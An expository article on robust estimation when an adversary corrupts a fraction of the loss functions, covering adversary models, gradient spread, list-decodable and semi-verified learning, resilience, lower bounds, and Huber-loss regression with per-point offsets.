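# Robust estimation when an adversary corrupts a fraction of the loss functions

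## Learning from losses that an adversary partly controls

Robust estimation is the branch of statistics that deals with datasets that are partly wrong. It goes back to work by John Tukey and Peter Huber in the 1960s. *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (Kamath, 2024) lists both malicious causes of error and innocent ones, such as a curator's mistakes or a statistical model that fits the world only roughly. The main malicious cause is data poisoning, in which an attacker plants fake examples in a model's training data, for instance by opening a fake user account. *Sever* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2019) adds the example of gene-expression data, where wrong labels and measurement errors produce outliers that share a pattern and take painstaking manual work to remove.

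### One loss per data point

Much of machine learning can be described using loss functions. A loss function f_i takes a parameter w, a vector of d numbers, and returns a number that measures how badly w fits data point i. For estimating a mean from points x_1, …, x_n, the loss is f_i(w) = ‖w − x_i‖², the squared distance from w to x_i. In linear regression, a data point consists of features x_i and a response y_i, and the loss is (y_i − ⟨w, x_i⟩)², where the inner product ⟨w, x_i⟩ is the prediction. Logistic regression sorts points into two classes, labelled y_i = +1 and y_i = −1, using the loss log(1 + exp(−y_i⟨w, x_i⟩)). This loss is near zero when ⟨w, x_i⟩ has the right sign and a large magnitude, and it grows roughly in proportion to that magnitude when the sign is wrong and the magnitude is large.

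Ordinary learning chooses the w that minimises the average of the n losses, and one bad loss can move that minimiser arbitrarily far. For example, the average squared-distance loss for four honest measurements, 4, 5, 5 and 6, is smallest at their mean, 5. If an adversary adds a fifth measurement of 105, the minimiser moves to 25. The adversary can move it to any target t by submitting 5t − 20. Similarly, in regression, one point with huge features and a response far off the true line pulls the fitted line towards itself. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019) note in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* that a single corrupted loss can also void the guarantees of gradient descent, the standard method of minimising a loss by small downhill steps.

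In the example, the median is still 5, and a learner could also discard the measurement of 105. These simple fixes fail in high dimensions. A point from a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation σ in each of d coordinates typically lies about σ√d from the mean, which is 100σ when d is 10,000. An adversary who controls a tenth of the data can place every fake point at that distance from the true mean, all in the same direction. No fake point is unusually far from the mean, but together they shift the average by 10σ.

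*Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016; usually cited in its 2017 conference version) introduced the setting in which losses replace data points. A learner receives n convex losses defined over a convex set H of permitted parameters. Of these, αn are good losses, drawn independently from a distribution of interest p*. The adversary chooses the remaining fraction ε = 1 − α, and the learner does not know which losses are good. The population loss f̄(w) is the expected loss of w under p*, and w* is the parameter that minimises it. The learner returns a parameter ŵ and aims to keep the excess loss f̄(ŵ) − f̄(w*) small. The radius r is the length of the longest vector in H, so ŵ is always within 2r of w*, which limits the damage the adversary can do.

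A function is convex if the straight line between any two points of its graph never passes below the graph. Every local minimum of such a function is a global one, so a computer can find it efficiently. A differentiable loss is strongly convex, at rate κ > 0, if for all w and w′

f_i(w′) − f_i(w) ≥ ⟨w′ − w, ∇f_i(w)⟩ + (κ/2)‖w′ − w‖²,

where ∇f_i(w) is the gradient, the vector of slopes of f_i at w. The inequality keeps the function above a bowl of fixed curvature. When it holds for the good losses, the excess loss is at least (κ/2)‖ŵ − w*‖², so a small excess loss forces ŵ to lie close to w*. The squared distance has κ = 2. A single regression loss in two or more dimensions has no positive κ at all: moving w at right angles to x_i changes neither the prediction nor the loss. The logistic loss is flat in the same directions.

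### What the adversary sees and may change

In the setting of Charikar and colleagues, the adversary sees the good losses before adding the bad ones. Most later work on datasets with a corrupted majority keeps this adversary, though *List-Decodable Covariance Estimation* (2022) also lets it tamper with the clean sample. Diakonikolas and colleagues let the adversary inspect all n clean draws and replace any εn of them, which the literature calls strong contamination.

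An adversary who can replace data points is more powerful than one who can only add them, because replacing includes deleting. Diakonikolas and Kane give an example on the real line. A distribution has mean x, puts probability ε on x, and puts no positive probability on any other single point. With clean data, the learner can draw samples until a value appears twice, and that value is the mean. An adversary who can only add points must leave the copies of x in place, but one who can replace a share ε of the sample can move them elsewhere, which removes the information that identified the mean.

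Huber's classical model has a weaker adversary, who must act without seeing the data. The adversary knows p* and the learner's method, and commits to a noise distribution N. The learner then receives independent draws from the mixture (1 − ε)p* + εN. This kind of adversary is called oblivious, and one who sees the sample is called adaptive.

Blanc and Valiant (2024) proved in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* that, for a very broad range of tasks, letting the adversary see the data before corrupting it increases the number of samples needed by at most a polynomial factor. Their conversion starts with an algorithm that tolerates an oblivious adversary, which does not see the data, on n points. To handle an adaptive adversary, it draws a larger sample of m points and runs the algorithm on n of them chosen at random. For a fixed tolerance, m of order n⁴(ln D)² is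 enough, where D is the number of different values the adversary can change a single point to.

The difficulty in the proof already appears with coin tosses. An adaptive adversary who may change half of a sample of fair tosses can make the whole sample heads or the whole sample tails, whichever takes fewer changes. An oblivious adversary can imitate this by first picking at random between an all-heads coin and an all-tails coin, but not by choosing a single biased coin. Blanc and Valiant show that, after subsampling, every adaptive adversary is close to some random choice of this kind. The extra samples needed for subsampling are sometimes unavoidable. Blanc and Valiant cite a result on testing the mean of a Gaussian, where n samples suffice against an oblivious adversary who adds points and roughly n^(4/3) are necessary against an adaptive one.

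The factor ln D matters when the domain is infinite. In *On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries*, Lechner, Bie and Kamath (2025) used a family of distributions from earlier work by Ben-David and colleagues. A learner can learn this family from clean data, and also when an oblivious adversary adds points. They proved that when an adaptive adversary adds points, no number of samples brings the error down to a constant multiple of the fraction added. They call the problem somewhat contrived. On a computer each coordinate has finitely many bits, so ln D is usually moderate, and Blanc and Valiant's result matters more for most practical purposes.

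### The spread of the good gradients

Charikar and colleagues state their guarantees in terms of a quantity that depends only on the good losses, so they don't have to specify what the adversary saw. As in the 10,000-dimensional example, fake points move a minimiser only if their gradients pull in a shared direction. If the good gradients vary little in every direction, a strong shared pull stands out.

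The gradient spread S makes "scatter little" precise. At a given w, take each good loss's gradient and subtract the gradient of f̄. Choose a direction, that is, a vector v of length 1, and compute the root-mean-square size of these deviations along v. S is the largest value that this can reach over all directions and all permitted w:

S² = max over w in H and ‖v‖ = 1 of (1/(αn)) · Σ ⟨v, ∇f_i(w) − ∇f̄(w)⟩²,

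with the sum running over the good losses. Equivalently, S is the largest singular value of the matrix whose columns are the deviations, divided by √(αn) and maximised over w.

To calculate S for a Gaussian mean, let the good points have mean μ and standard deviation σ in every direction, and use the loss ½‖w − x_i‖². The gradient at w is w − x_i, and the gradient of f̄ is w − μ. Their difference is μ − x_i, which does not depend on w. So S² is the largest eigenvalue of the average of (x_i − μ)(x_i − μ)ᵀ over the good points. As the number of good points grows, that matrix tends to σ² times the identity, so S tends to σ. (Without the factor ½, both S and κ double, and their ratio stays the same.) A single deviation has length about σ√d, but S has no factor of √d because it measures the spread along one direction at a time. Charikar and colleagues show more generally that S is of order σ once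 αn exceeds d by a logarithmic factor, provided that the gradients have tails no heavier than a Gaussian's and change smoothly with w.

The good points may have heavier tails. If we know only that their covariance is at most σ² in every direction, rare extreme points can inflate S by a factor that, under the classical bound, grows with the logarithm of the sample size. Charikar and colleagues prove that, given at least d draws, with overwhelming probability some half of them has a spread of at most √24·σ, about 4.9σ. They then count only that half as good, which halves α. This relabelling is valid because their analysis doesn't require the good losses to be random.

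The analysis also covers an adversary that replaces good losses, by bounding how much S can grow. Deleting good losses can only reduce the sum in the formula, but the divisor falls from n to αn, so S rises by a factor of at most 1/√α. At α = ¾, the increase is at most about 15 per cent.

Regression behaves less well than mean estimation, because its gradients depend on w. With independent noise of variance 1, the variance of the gradients in direction v is at most

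4E[⟨v, x⟩²] + 4E[⟨v, x⟩²⟨w − w*, x⟩²],

as Diakonikolas and Kane compute. The second term needs a bound on the fourth moments of the features, and it grows with the square of the distance from w to w*. A learner who allows a large radius r may therefore face a large S.

A small S does not guarantee a useful result. Charikar and colleagues consider logistic regression with standard Gaussian features and labels that follow a linear rule exactly. There S is a constant, and r probably is too. If so, their general bound on the excess loss, which is proportional to Sr/√α, is also a constant. But the parameter w = 0, which requires no learning, already has loss log 2 (about 0.69) on every point, so a bound of that order guarantees almost nothing.

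It is now standard to assume a bound on how much the gradients vary. *Optimal Rates for Robust Stochastic Convex Optimization* (2024), for example, assumes that the gradients have bounded covariance and gives efficient algorithms whose excess loss under ε-contamination is optimal up to logarithmic factors.

### When the good data are not a majority

When α = ½, no condition on S can guarantee that a single answer is close to the truth. Suppose that 500 points lie around 0 and another 500 lie around 100, in clusters of identical shape. Either cluster could be the real one, with the other a shifted copy made by the adversary. The learner sees the same data in both cases, so it must give the same answer, which is at least 50 away from the truth in one of them. More data do not help, and the adversary can make the gap as wide as H allows. A smaller α allows more fake clusters. Diakonikolas and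 Kane observe that the adversary can make the data form on the order of 1/α clusters, each a plausible sample from a good distribution, so at α = 0.1 there can be ten clusters, nine of them fake.

Charikar and colleagues conjectured that such symmetries might be the only obstacle. Bad data that resemble the good data can bias the answer only a little. To bias it more, they have to look different, and a learner can then separate them into their own cluster. But the learner cannot tell which cluster contains the good data. There are two ways to handle this ambiguity.

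One is to return several answers. A problem is list-decodable, with list size m and a given error, if an efficient algorithm can output at most m answers, at least one of which is accurate to within that error. Maria-Florina Balcan and colleagues introduced the notion in 2008, by analogy with error-correcting codes whose decoder may return a short list of messages. The two-cluster example needs a list of two, and the general goal is a list of length about 1/α, or at worst polynomial in 1/α.

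The other option is to ask for a little trusted data. In semi-verified learning, the learner receives the same n points, αn of them good, together with k verified points known to come from p*. In the two-cluster example, one verified point near 100 is enough to identify the right cluster. A method for either model can be turned into a method for the other. Given a list of m candidate answers, about log m verified points should suffice to pick a good one. Conversely, a method that needs k verified points can produce a list if we run it repeatedly, each time replacing the verified points with k points drawn at random from the untrusted data. With α = 0.1 and k = 2, about one pair in a hundred is entirely good, so a list of a few hundred answers very probably contains one that came from good data.

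Crowdsourced labels and readings from unreliable sensors suit the semi-verified model, since someone can usually check a few entries by hand even when checking them all would be too expensive. A fixed budget often buys either a small accurate dataset or a large doubtful one. *A Data Prism* (2017) analyzes crowdsourcing with yes-or-no questions. Each worker answers a random selection of the questions. A fraction α of the workers are reliable apart from occasional mistakes, and the rest may give any answers and even collude against the learner. The learner also gets the true answers to k random questions. The k it needs depends on α and on the required accuracy and confidence, but not on the total number of questions.

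## What could be recovered with unlimited computation

With unlimited running time, a learner can search the data for subsets that behave like a clean sample. Charikar and colleagues work through such a search for the simplest task, estimating the mean of points x_1, …, x_n. The search is too slow to run on a real dataset, but its analysis is short and explains the factor S/√α in the guarantees of the efficient methods.

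### The search for stable sets

A set J of points is stable if it has at least αn members and every subset of J with at least α²n/2 members has a mean within distance Δ of the mean of J. For example, if n = 100,000 and α = 0.1, the mean of a stable set of 10,000 points moves by at most Δ even if someone deletes all but 500 points of their choice.

The learner starts with an empty list. It looks for a stable set that shares at most α²n/2 points with each set already on the list, adds it, and repeats until no such set remains. It then returns the mean of each set on the list.

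The list stays short because the sets barely overlap. By inclusion-exclusion, the union of m sets has at least as many points as the sum of their sizes minus the sum of their pairwise overlaps. Suppose the list reached m = 2/α sets (taking 2/α to be a whole number). The sizes would add up to at least 2n. There would be m(m − 1)/2 pairs, with a total overlap of at most

(m(m − 1)/2) · (α²n/2) = (1 − α/2)n,

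so the union would have at least (1 + α/2)n points, which is more than the dataset contains. The search therefore stops with fewer than 2/α sets. At α = 0.1 that means at most 19.

Suppose the good points form a stable set G. When the search stops, either G is on the list or G shares more than α²n/2 points with some J on the list, since otherwise the learner could have added G. Let T be the shared points. T is a large enough subset of both G and J that its mean lies within Δ of each of their means, so those two means are at most 2Δ apart. The argument requires no assumption about the bad points except their number. Charikar and colleagues describe this as a kind of duality, in which a statistic that hardly changes when we delete most of the good data can also be recovered after an adversary adds a large amount of bad data.

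The computation required is enormous. A dataset of only 1,000 points has more than 10^139 subsets of size 100, and it is not clear how to efficiently test even one of them for stability.

### Where the factor S/√α comes from

To get a test that a computer can run, Charikar and colleagues relax the stability condition. Let μ_J be the mean of J, set c_i = 1 if point i belongs to the subset T and c_i = 0 otherwise, and write A_ij for the inner product ⟨x_i − μ_J, x_j − μ_J⟩. After squaring, the condition for T becomes

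Σ A_ij c_i c_j ≤ Δ² (Σ c_i)².

The difficulty is that each c_i must be 0 or 1. The relaxation puts a matrix C in place of the products c_i c_j, and requires only that C has no negative eigenvalues, that its entries lie between 0 and 1, and that its trace (the sum of its diagonal) is at least α²n/2. Every subset T yields such a matrix, but so do many things that are not subsets, so the relaxed condition is stricter than stability:

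tr(AC) ≤ Δ² tr(C)² for all such C.

The squared trace still makes this non-convex. But tr(C) is at least α²n/2, so it is enough to have tr(AC) ≤ (α²n/2)·Δ²·tr(C) for every C without negative eigenvalues. That holds exactly when the largest eigenvalue of A is at most α²nΔ²/2. For a set of αn points with spread S around its own mean, the largest eigenvalue of A is αnS². The set therefore passes whenever

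Δ ≥ S·√(2/α).

The formula can also be explained directly. In any one direction, the squared deviations of the αn points add up to at most αnS². In the worst case, a subset of α²n/2 points accounts for the whole sum. The root-mean-square deviation of that subset is then S·√(2/α), so its mean can deviate by at most that much.

With this Δ, the search returns fewer than 2/α means, one of which lies within 2√2·S/√α of the mean of the good points. At α = 0.1, with enough data for S to be close to σ, that distance is about 9σ in any dimension. By comparison, a typical good point in 10,000 dimensions is 100σ from the mean. The main semidefinite program of the 2017 paper is a somewhat less direct relaxation of the same search, in which a single ellipse represents the means of all the stable sets at once.

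The relaxation is loose when the good data have thin tails. In a very large Gaussian sample, the worst subset consists of the points furthest out in one direction. At α = 0.01, these are the top 0.5% of points, and their mean is 2.9σ from the centre, whereas S·√(2/α) is 14σ. The relaxed test has to allow for the much heavier tails that a bound on the variance permits.

### Resilience

Steinhardt, Charikar and Valiant (2017), in *Resilience*, generalized stability to cover small deletions as well as large ones. A set G is (ρ, η)-resilient around a point μ if every subset with at least (1 − η)|G| members has its mean within ρ of μ. Distance can be measured in any norm. A stable set of αn points is (Δ, 1 − α/2)-resilient around its own mean. Let ρ(η) be the smallest ρ for which the good points are (ρ, η)-resilient, where η is the fraction of them that may be deleted.

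When the bad points are a minority, the learner looks for any set of (1 − ε)n points that is as resilient as the good points should be, and returns its centre. That set and the good set each leave out εn points, so they share at least (1 − 2ε)n points, which is a fraction 1 − ε/(1 − ε) of each set. By resilience, the mean of the shared points is within ρ(ε/(1 − ε)) of both centres, so the error is at most 2ρ(ε/(1 − ε)). At ε = 0.1, the damage an adversary can do by adding points is therefore at most 2ρ(1/9), where ρ(1/9) bounds how far the good mean moves when a ninth of the good points are deleted.

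When the good points may be a minority, Steinhardt and colleagues collect disjoint resilient sets of at least αn/2 points each until they can find no more, which gives at most 2/α sets. Fewer than αn/2 good points are left over, because otherwise they would form another set to add. So at least αn/2 good points are in the collection, and they make up at least a fraction α/2 of one of its sets. The centre of that set is within (16/α)·ρ(α/4) of μ, so a learner that returns one of the centres at random achieves this error with probability at least α/2.

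A bound on how far small deletions can move the mean also limits how far any small piece of the set can be from the centre. If removing a share η of a set moves its mean by ρ, the mean of the removed part must lie ((1 − η)/η)·ρ from the original mean, in the opposite direction. This is why the bound can involve deleting only a share α/4 of the good points, even though the overlap in the proof may be a tiny part of them.

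To apply this to a distribution, suppose that its q-th moments are bounded: E|⟨v, x − μ⟩|^q ≤ σ^q for every direction v, with q at least 2. By Hölder's inequality, a share η of the distribution can contribute at most σ·η^(1−1/q) to the mean in any direction, so for η up to a half ρ(η) is of that order. Substituting into the two bounds gives

- an error of order σ·ε^(1−1/q) when a small fraction ε is bad;
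- an error of order σ·α^(−1/q), with probability of order α, when only a fraction α is good.

At q = 2 these are σ√ε and σ/√α, and each further bounded moment improves both. For a small corrupted fraction, Steinhardt and colleagues show that about d^1.5/ε + d/ε² samples are enough, and they suspect that the dependence on d could be reduced to d log d. The sample's own q-th moments converge only after about d^(q/2) samples, but resilience holds well before that, at least after a few points are removed, and these can be counted as bad points in the analysis.

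Bounded spread implies resilience, and a partial converse holds. For Euclidean distance, Steinhardt and colleagues prove that a (ρ, ½)-resilient set always contains half of its points with variance at most 288ρ² in every direction, a spread of at most about 17ρ, regardless of dimension. Up to constants, (ρ, ½)-resilience is the same as a bound on the average absolute deviation in every direction, so the theorem turns a bound on first moments into a bound on second moments for half of the points. The analogous statement for third moments is false. Because of this theorem, an algorithm that relies on bounded variance can also handle data that are only resilient. Their polynomial-time algorithm does so in a range of norms, but when most data are bad its error grows like 1/α, compared with 1/√α for the search with unlimited computation.

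### Hiding the true mean inside one wide Gaussian

The search gives an upper limit on the error. For a lower limit, Charikar and colleagues construct a dataset that fits many different true means equally well, so no amount of computation or extra data can reveal which one is correct.

Let the whole dataset, good and bad points together, follow a Gaussian N(0, Σ₀). A distribution p* could have generated the good points if α times its density never exceeds the density of this Gaussian. The adversary then draws the bad points from what remains after subtracting α·p*, so the mixture is exactly N(0, Σ₀).

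A shifted copy of the wide Gaussian does not fit underneath. The ratio of its density to the original grows without limit in the direction of the shift, so some part of it always sticks out. The solution is to make the hidden Gaussian narrower in that direction. With L = log(1/α), the distribution N(μ, Σ₀ − μμᵀ/L) fits whenever

μᵀ Σ₀⁻¹ μ ≤ L²/(1 + L).

For small α this allows a shift of about √L standard deviations. At α = 0.01 in one dimension, a Gaussian with mean 1.95 and standard deviation 0.42, scaled to one per cent of the total mass, fits under the standard normal curve. Its share of the density is largest near 2.4, where it is only about a quarter.

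In one dimension, a learner could cover all the possible means with a few answers. In k dimensions it cannot. Let σ_k² be the k-th largest eigenvalue of Σ₀, and write t = L/√(1 + L). Every point of a k-dimensional ball of radius t·σ_k is a possible mean. A volume argument finds at least 2^k points in that ball, spaced so that no single answer is closer than t·σ_k/4 to two of them. A list of 2^(k−1) answers misses at least half. Lemma 7.1 of the 2017 paper states the result: with probability at least ½, every one of up to 2^(k−1) candidates has an error of at least

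(σ_k/4) · log(1/α)/√(1 + log(1/α)),

even if the learner knows that p* is Gaussian and that its covariance is at most Σ₀.

The lemma rules out replacing S, which depends on the direction in which the good data vary most, with the average variation over all directions, which can be far smaller. At α = 0.01, a list of 200 answers cannot reliably achieve an error below 0.49·σ_9, where σ_9 measures the variation in the ninth most variable direction, however little the data vary in the thousands of others. Nearly the same proof covers the linear losses −⟨w, x_i⟩ with ‖w‖ ≤ r, which are not strongly convex. The lower bound on the excess loss is then r times as large, so an error proportional to the radius is also unavoidable.

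Verified data do not remove the obstacle cheaply. Suppose that some method beats the bound of Lemma 7.1 with probability at least ½, using m verified points. The conversion from the previous section, which runs the method on random untrusted points, turns it into a list of 2/α^m answers that beats the bound with probability above ½. By the lemma, that list must have at least 2^(k−1) entries. Solving for m gives Corollary 7.2:

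m ≥ (k − 2)/log₂(1/α).

When the data have variance at most σ² in each of 10,000 directions and α = 0.1, an error below 0.32σ requires at least 3,010 verified points. A learner who averaged only the verified points would need about 100,000. A few verified points can still be very useful to a learner who accepts a larger error.

### The right dependence on α

These results left a gap. The upper bounds of the 2017 paper grow like 1/√α, the lower bounds only like √log(1/α), and Charikar and colleagues could not say which was right, or whether the truth lay in between. Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart (2017), in *List-Decodable Robust Mean Estimation and Learning Mixtures of Spherical Gaussians*, settled the question for means. As the figures for Gaussian tails suggest, the answer depends on what the learner may assume about the good data. Up to constant factors, the best possible errors with a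 list of order 1/α are:

| Good data | Best possible error | Growth factor at α = 0.01 | At α = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance at most σ² in every direction | σ·α^(−1/2) | 10 | 100 |
| Fourth moments at most σ⁴ in every direction | σ·α^(−1/4) | 3.2 | 10 |
| Gaussian with the identity as covariance | √log(1/α) | 2.1 | 3.0 |

For any even q, bounded q-th moments give α^(−1/q), so the rate from the resilience argument was already the best possible.

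The upper bounds come from another exponential-time search, which uses tail probabilities where the stable-set search uses means of subsets. Let u be a distance such that, in each direction, a good point is further than u from the mean with probability at most α/20. A location x is plausible if the dataset contains αn points of which, in every direction, all but a fraction α/10 are within u of x. The true mean is plausible once the sample is large enough. If two plausible locations are at least 2u apart, no point can be within u of both in the direction joining them, so their sets of αn points hardly overlap. The same kind of counting as before then shows that fewer than 5/α plausible locations can all be at least 2u from one another. Some list of fewer than 5/α locations therefore has a member within 2u of each plausible location, including the true mean. Only u depends on the distribution.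 Chebyshev's inequality gives u = σ·√(20/α) under bounded variance, while for a Gaussian u is of order σ·√log(1/α).

For Gaussian data, Lemma 7.1 matches this upper bound, but only when the learner does not know the covariance. Its hidden Gaussian was narrower in one direction, so a learner who knew that the covariance was the identity could reject it. To cover the case of known covariance, Diakonikolas and colleagues choose a different distribution for the whole dataset. They place (1/α)^b Gaussians, all with identity covariance, in random directions at a distance of order √(log(1/α)/b) from the origin. At each point they take the largest of these densities, then rescale the result to integrate to 1. The total before rescaling is at most 1/α, so each Gaussian fits inside as an α-share of the data. In a high enough dimension the random directions are almost perpendicular, which keeps the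 means apart. Therefore, no list whose length is polynomial in 1/α can guarantee an error of smaller order than √log(1/α).

The example for bounded variance is simpler. Let each of the d coordinates of a data point be independent, equal to 1/√(2α) with probability α, −1/√(2α) with probability α, and 0 otherwise. Each coordinate then has variance 1. Pick a coordinate i and let the good points be those with a positive i-th coordinate. They make up a share α of the data, their variance is at most 1 in every direction, and their mean is 1/√(2α) along axis i and zero elsewhere. The data distribution is the same for every choice of i, so there are d possible means, each at distance 1/√α from all the others. If the list has fewer than d/2 entries, then for at least half of the choices of i, every entry is at least 1/(2√α) from the true mean. At α = 0.01 this error is 5, and once d is large, no list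 whose length depends only on α can avoid it.

The good points in this example have a spread S of about 1, and the loss ½‖w − x_i‖² has κ = 1. So if a learner knows only S and κ, no method can guarantee a distance to w* better than order S/(κ√α), whatever its running time. For means, unlimited computation therefore would not remove the factor 1/√α from the efficient guarantees. A better guarantee requires an assumption about the good data beyond their variance, such as bounded higher moments or a Gaussian shape. Whether an efficient algorithm can exploit that assumption is a separate question.

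## Linear regression with an offset for each response

The searches of the previous section are too slow to run. Linear regression has a far simpler method, which works when the adversary can change the responses y_i but not the features x_i. It gives every data point a parameter of its own, an offset e_i that absorbs whatever the fitted line cannot explain:

y_i = ⟨w, x_i⟩ + e_i + noise,

where e_i = 0 for the good points. She and Owen (2010), in *Outlier Detection Using Nonconvex Penalized Regression*, study this as the mean-shift model. It has n + d unknowns and only n data points, so the learner has to restrict the offsets. Otherwise w = 0 and e_i = y_i would fit any dataset perfectly.

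Ideally the learner would allow at most εn offsets to differ from zero. An offset equal to a point's whole residual removes that point from the fit, so this amounts to trying every set of εn points to delete. The relaxation charges for the total size of the offsets instead of their number:

minimise Σ ½(y_i − ⟨w, x_i⟩ − e_i)² + λ Σ |e_i| over w and e_1, …, e_n.

This problem is convex in w and the offsets together. The number λ > 0 is the price of one unit of offset.

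### From offsets to the Huber loss

For a fixed w, each offset can be chosen separately. Write r for the residual y_i − ⟨w, x_i⟩ and minimise ½(r − e)² + λ|e| over e. If the best e is positive, the derivative e − r + λ must be zero there, so e = r − λ, which is positive only when r > λ. By symmetry, e = r + λ when r < −λ. For residuals between −λ and λ the best offset is zero. Substituting these values back leaves a cost that depends only on r:

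- ½r² if |r| ≤ λ;
- λ|r| − ½λ² if |r| > λ.

The offset program is equivalent to linear regression with the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small residuals and linear for large ones. She and Owen credit this observation to earlier work by Gannaz and by Antoniadis, and extend it to the case where the learner also estimates the noise level.

The slope of the Huber loss is the residual clipped to the range from −λ to λ. At the minimum over w, the sum of the features x_i, each multiplied by its clipped residual, is zero. Each point's term in this sum has norm at most λ‖x_i‖, however wrong its response is. A very large λ gives least squares. As λ approaches zero, the method becomes median regression, which minimises Σ|r|.

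In a noiseless example with features 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 and true slope 2, the correct responses are 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, but the adversary changes the last one to 65. Least squares through the origin then gives a slope of 7. With offsets and λ = 1, the bad point pulls the slope up with force 5 × 1, and the four good points pull it back with force (1 + 4 + 9 + 16)(w − 2) = 30(w − 2). These forces balance at w = 2 + 1/6, about 2.17, and would still balance there if the adversary had changed the response to 65 million. The bad point receives an offset of about 53.2, a little less than the true corruption of 55, and the other points receive none.

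### When the adversary sees the features

The same balance of pulls predicts the error in higher dimensions. Let the features be standard Gaussian. An adversary who sees them can choose its εn responses so that all of their pulls have a positive component along one direction v. Since |⟨v, x_i⟩| averages about 0.8, these components add up to about 0.8λεn. If w is off by a distance t along v, the good points pull back with roughly (1 − ε)nt, provided most of their residuals stay below λ. The two pulls are equal at t ≈ 0.8λε/(1 − ε), so the error should grow in proportion to ε. Lowering λ far below the noise level σ doesn't reduce the error further, because the noise then causes the good residuals to be clipped too.

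The first proofs gave a weaker bound. Nguyen and Tran (2011), in *Robust Lasso with missing and grossly corrupted observations*, considered a w with only k non-zero coordinates out of d, where d may exceed n. They added a second penalty, on Σ|w_j|, which favours such parameters. For standard Gaussian features, they need n to be at least a constant times k log d, and the corrupted fraction to be below a small constant. The combined error in w and the (rescaled) offsets is then at most of order

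σ√(k log d · log n / n) + σ√(ε log n).

Recovery is exact when there is no noise. With noise, the second term is of order √ε instead of ε. A term of that size is hard to avoid in a joint bound because an unknown offset cannot be separated from the noise in the same response.

Dalalyan and Thompson (2019), in *Outlier-robust estimation of a sparse linear model using ℓ1-penalized Huber's M-estimator*, bounded the error in w alone. Their proof relies on incoherence, meaning that no combination of Gaussian features closely resembles a vector that is zero on most data points. Errors in the offsets therefore have only a small effect on the estimate of w. For the same program, with λ of order σ√log n, they proved an error bound of order σ√(k log d/n) + σε log n. The proof requires k log d + εn log n to be at most a small constant times n. Ignoring logarithms, replacing √ε by ε is a tenfold improvement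 at ε = 0.01.

Dalalyan and Thompson concede that their constants are too large for practical use. But in their simulation, with n = 1,000, d = 100 and up to a quarter of the responses corrupted, the root-mean-square error grew linearly with ε.

Clean features contain more information than the Huber loss uses. Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Regression with Adaptive Contamination in Response*, let the adversary corrupt each response with probability ε, using a distribution that may depend on x_i. They showed that the best possible error is of order

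σ√(d/n) + σε/√log(nε²/d + e),

where e is the base of the natural logarithm. For a fixed ε this tends to zero as n/d grows, which contradicts an earlier lower bound that they found to be mistaken. The reason is easiest to see in one dimension. The adversary can shift the typical response at x by about σε, but that changes the estimated slope by only σε/|x|. A learner who keeps only the points with large |x_i| therefore gets a better slope, until too few points are left.

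The gain is small, and efficient algorithms apparently cannot achieve it. Even when nε²/d is a million, the error improves by a factor of only about 3.7, ignoring constants. In many dimensions the method has to search over all directions, while median regression runs efficiently and has error of order σ(√(d/n) + ε). Diakonikolas and colleagues give evidence that no efficient method does much better. Their lower bound covers statistical query algorithms, which access the data only through approximate averages, as gradient descent does. To reduce the error to σε/m, such an algorithm needs either a super-polynomial number of queries or a number of samples that grows like d to a power of order m². The gain disappears if the adversary may corrupt some feature values more often than others while keeping the average rate at ε. The adversary can then concentrate its corruptions on the large |x_i|,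 and the best possible error returns to order σ(√(d/n) + ε).

### When the adversary cannot see the features

An adversary that sees the features x_i and controls a majority of the responses can make those responses fit a different line w′ by setting the offsets to e_i = ⟨w′ − w*, x_i⟩. If the adversary must choose the offsets before the features are drawn, it cannot do this, and a small minority of good responses can be enough to estimate w*.

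The clipped gradients now point in unrelated directions and mostly cancel. Each has length at most about λ√d, so the sum of n of them has length about λ√(nd) rather than a multiple of n. At distance t from the true coefficients, the αn good points contribute about αnt in the opposite direction. Equating the two gives t² ≈ λ²d/(α²n). d'Orsi, Novikov and Steurer (2020), in *Consistent regression when oblivious outliers overwhelm*, proved that this is the right rate. They count a response as good if its total noise is at most 1 in absolute value, and use the Huber loss with λ = 2. For standard Gaussian features and n ≥ C·d/α², where C is a constant, the squared error is of order d/(α²n) with probability at least 1 − 2^(−d). Earlier analyses needed either d²/α² samples or an α of at least 1/log n.

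At α = 0.01, 99 per cent of the responses may be arbitrary, and the bound requires 10,000C samples per dimension. d'Orsi and colleagues also give a method that needs no optimisation software. For each coordinate j, it takes the median of the ratios y_i/x_ij. It then subtracts the resulting prediction from the responses and repeats the process a logarithmic number of times with fresh samples. Its running time is proportional to nd, up to logarithmic factors, and its squared error is larger than the Huber estimator's by a factor of log d.

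Nguyen and Tran had already allowed a corrupted share arbitrarily close to one, even with the more demanding goal of finding exactly which coordinates of w and which offsets are non-zero, along with their signs. Their theorem does not contradict the limit of one half for an adversary who sees everything, because it treats the offsets as fixed and the features as random. When the features have identity covariance, the theorem requires on the order of k log d · log n/α² samples as α becomes small, and every non-zero entry must be large enough to stand out from the noise. They tested the program with d between 128 and 512 and half of the responses corrupted, at random positions and by random amounts. It found the right signs in most trials until n/log n fell to about 2k log(d − k), where the success rate began to fall sharply. The experiment confirms the predicted sample size, but random corruption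 is much milder than an adversary's. *Consistent Estimation for PCA and Sparse Regression with Oblivious Outliers* (2021) later combined the Huber loss with other penalties to handle further problems, including finding the main directions of variation in a matrix.

If the good responses are noisy, every method needs at least order d/α² samples, but order d/α can be enough if they are exact. A wrong parameter fits at most about d responses exactly, while the true one fits αn, so searching for the parameter with the most exact fits works once αn is well above d. At α = 0.01, that means about 100 samples per dimension instead of 10,000. The known efficient algorithms still need order d/α² samples.

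Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Computation Tradeoffs for Noiseless Linear Regression with Oblivious Contamination*, give evidence that efficient algorithms cannot avoid the factor 1/α². In their hard example, the corruption takes values on a grid with spacing of order α, with probabilities that follow a Gaussian curve. The value zero then has probability of order α, as the model requires. But an algorithm that uses only approximate averages can hardly distinguish the grid from a continuous Gaussian, under which no response is exact. This gives a lower bound of order √d/α², up to logarithmic factors, for efficient statistical query algorithms. They conjecture that √d can be raised to d.

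### A distant point needs no offset

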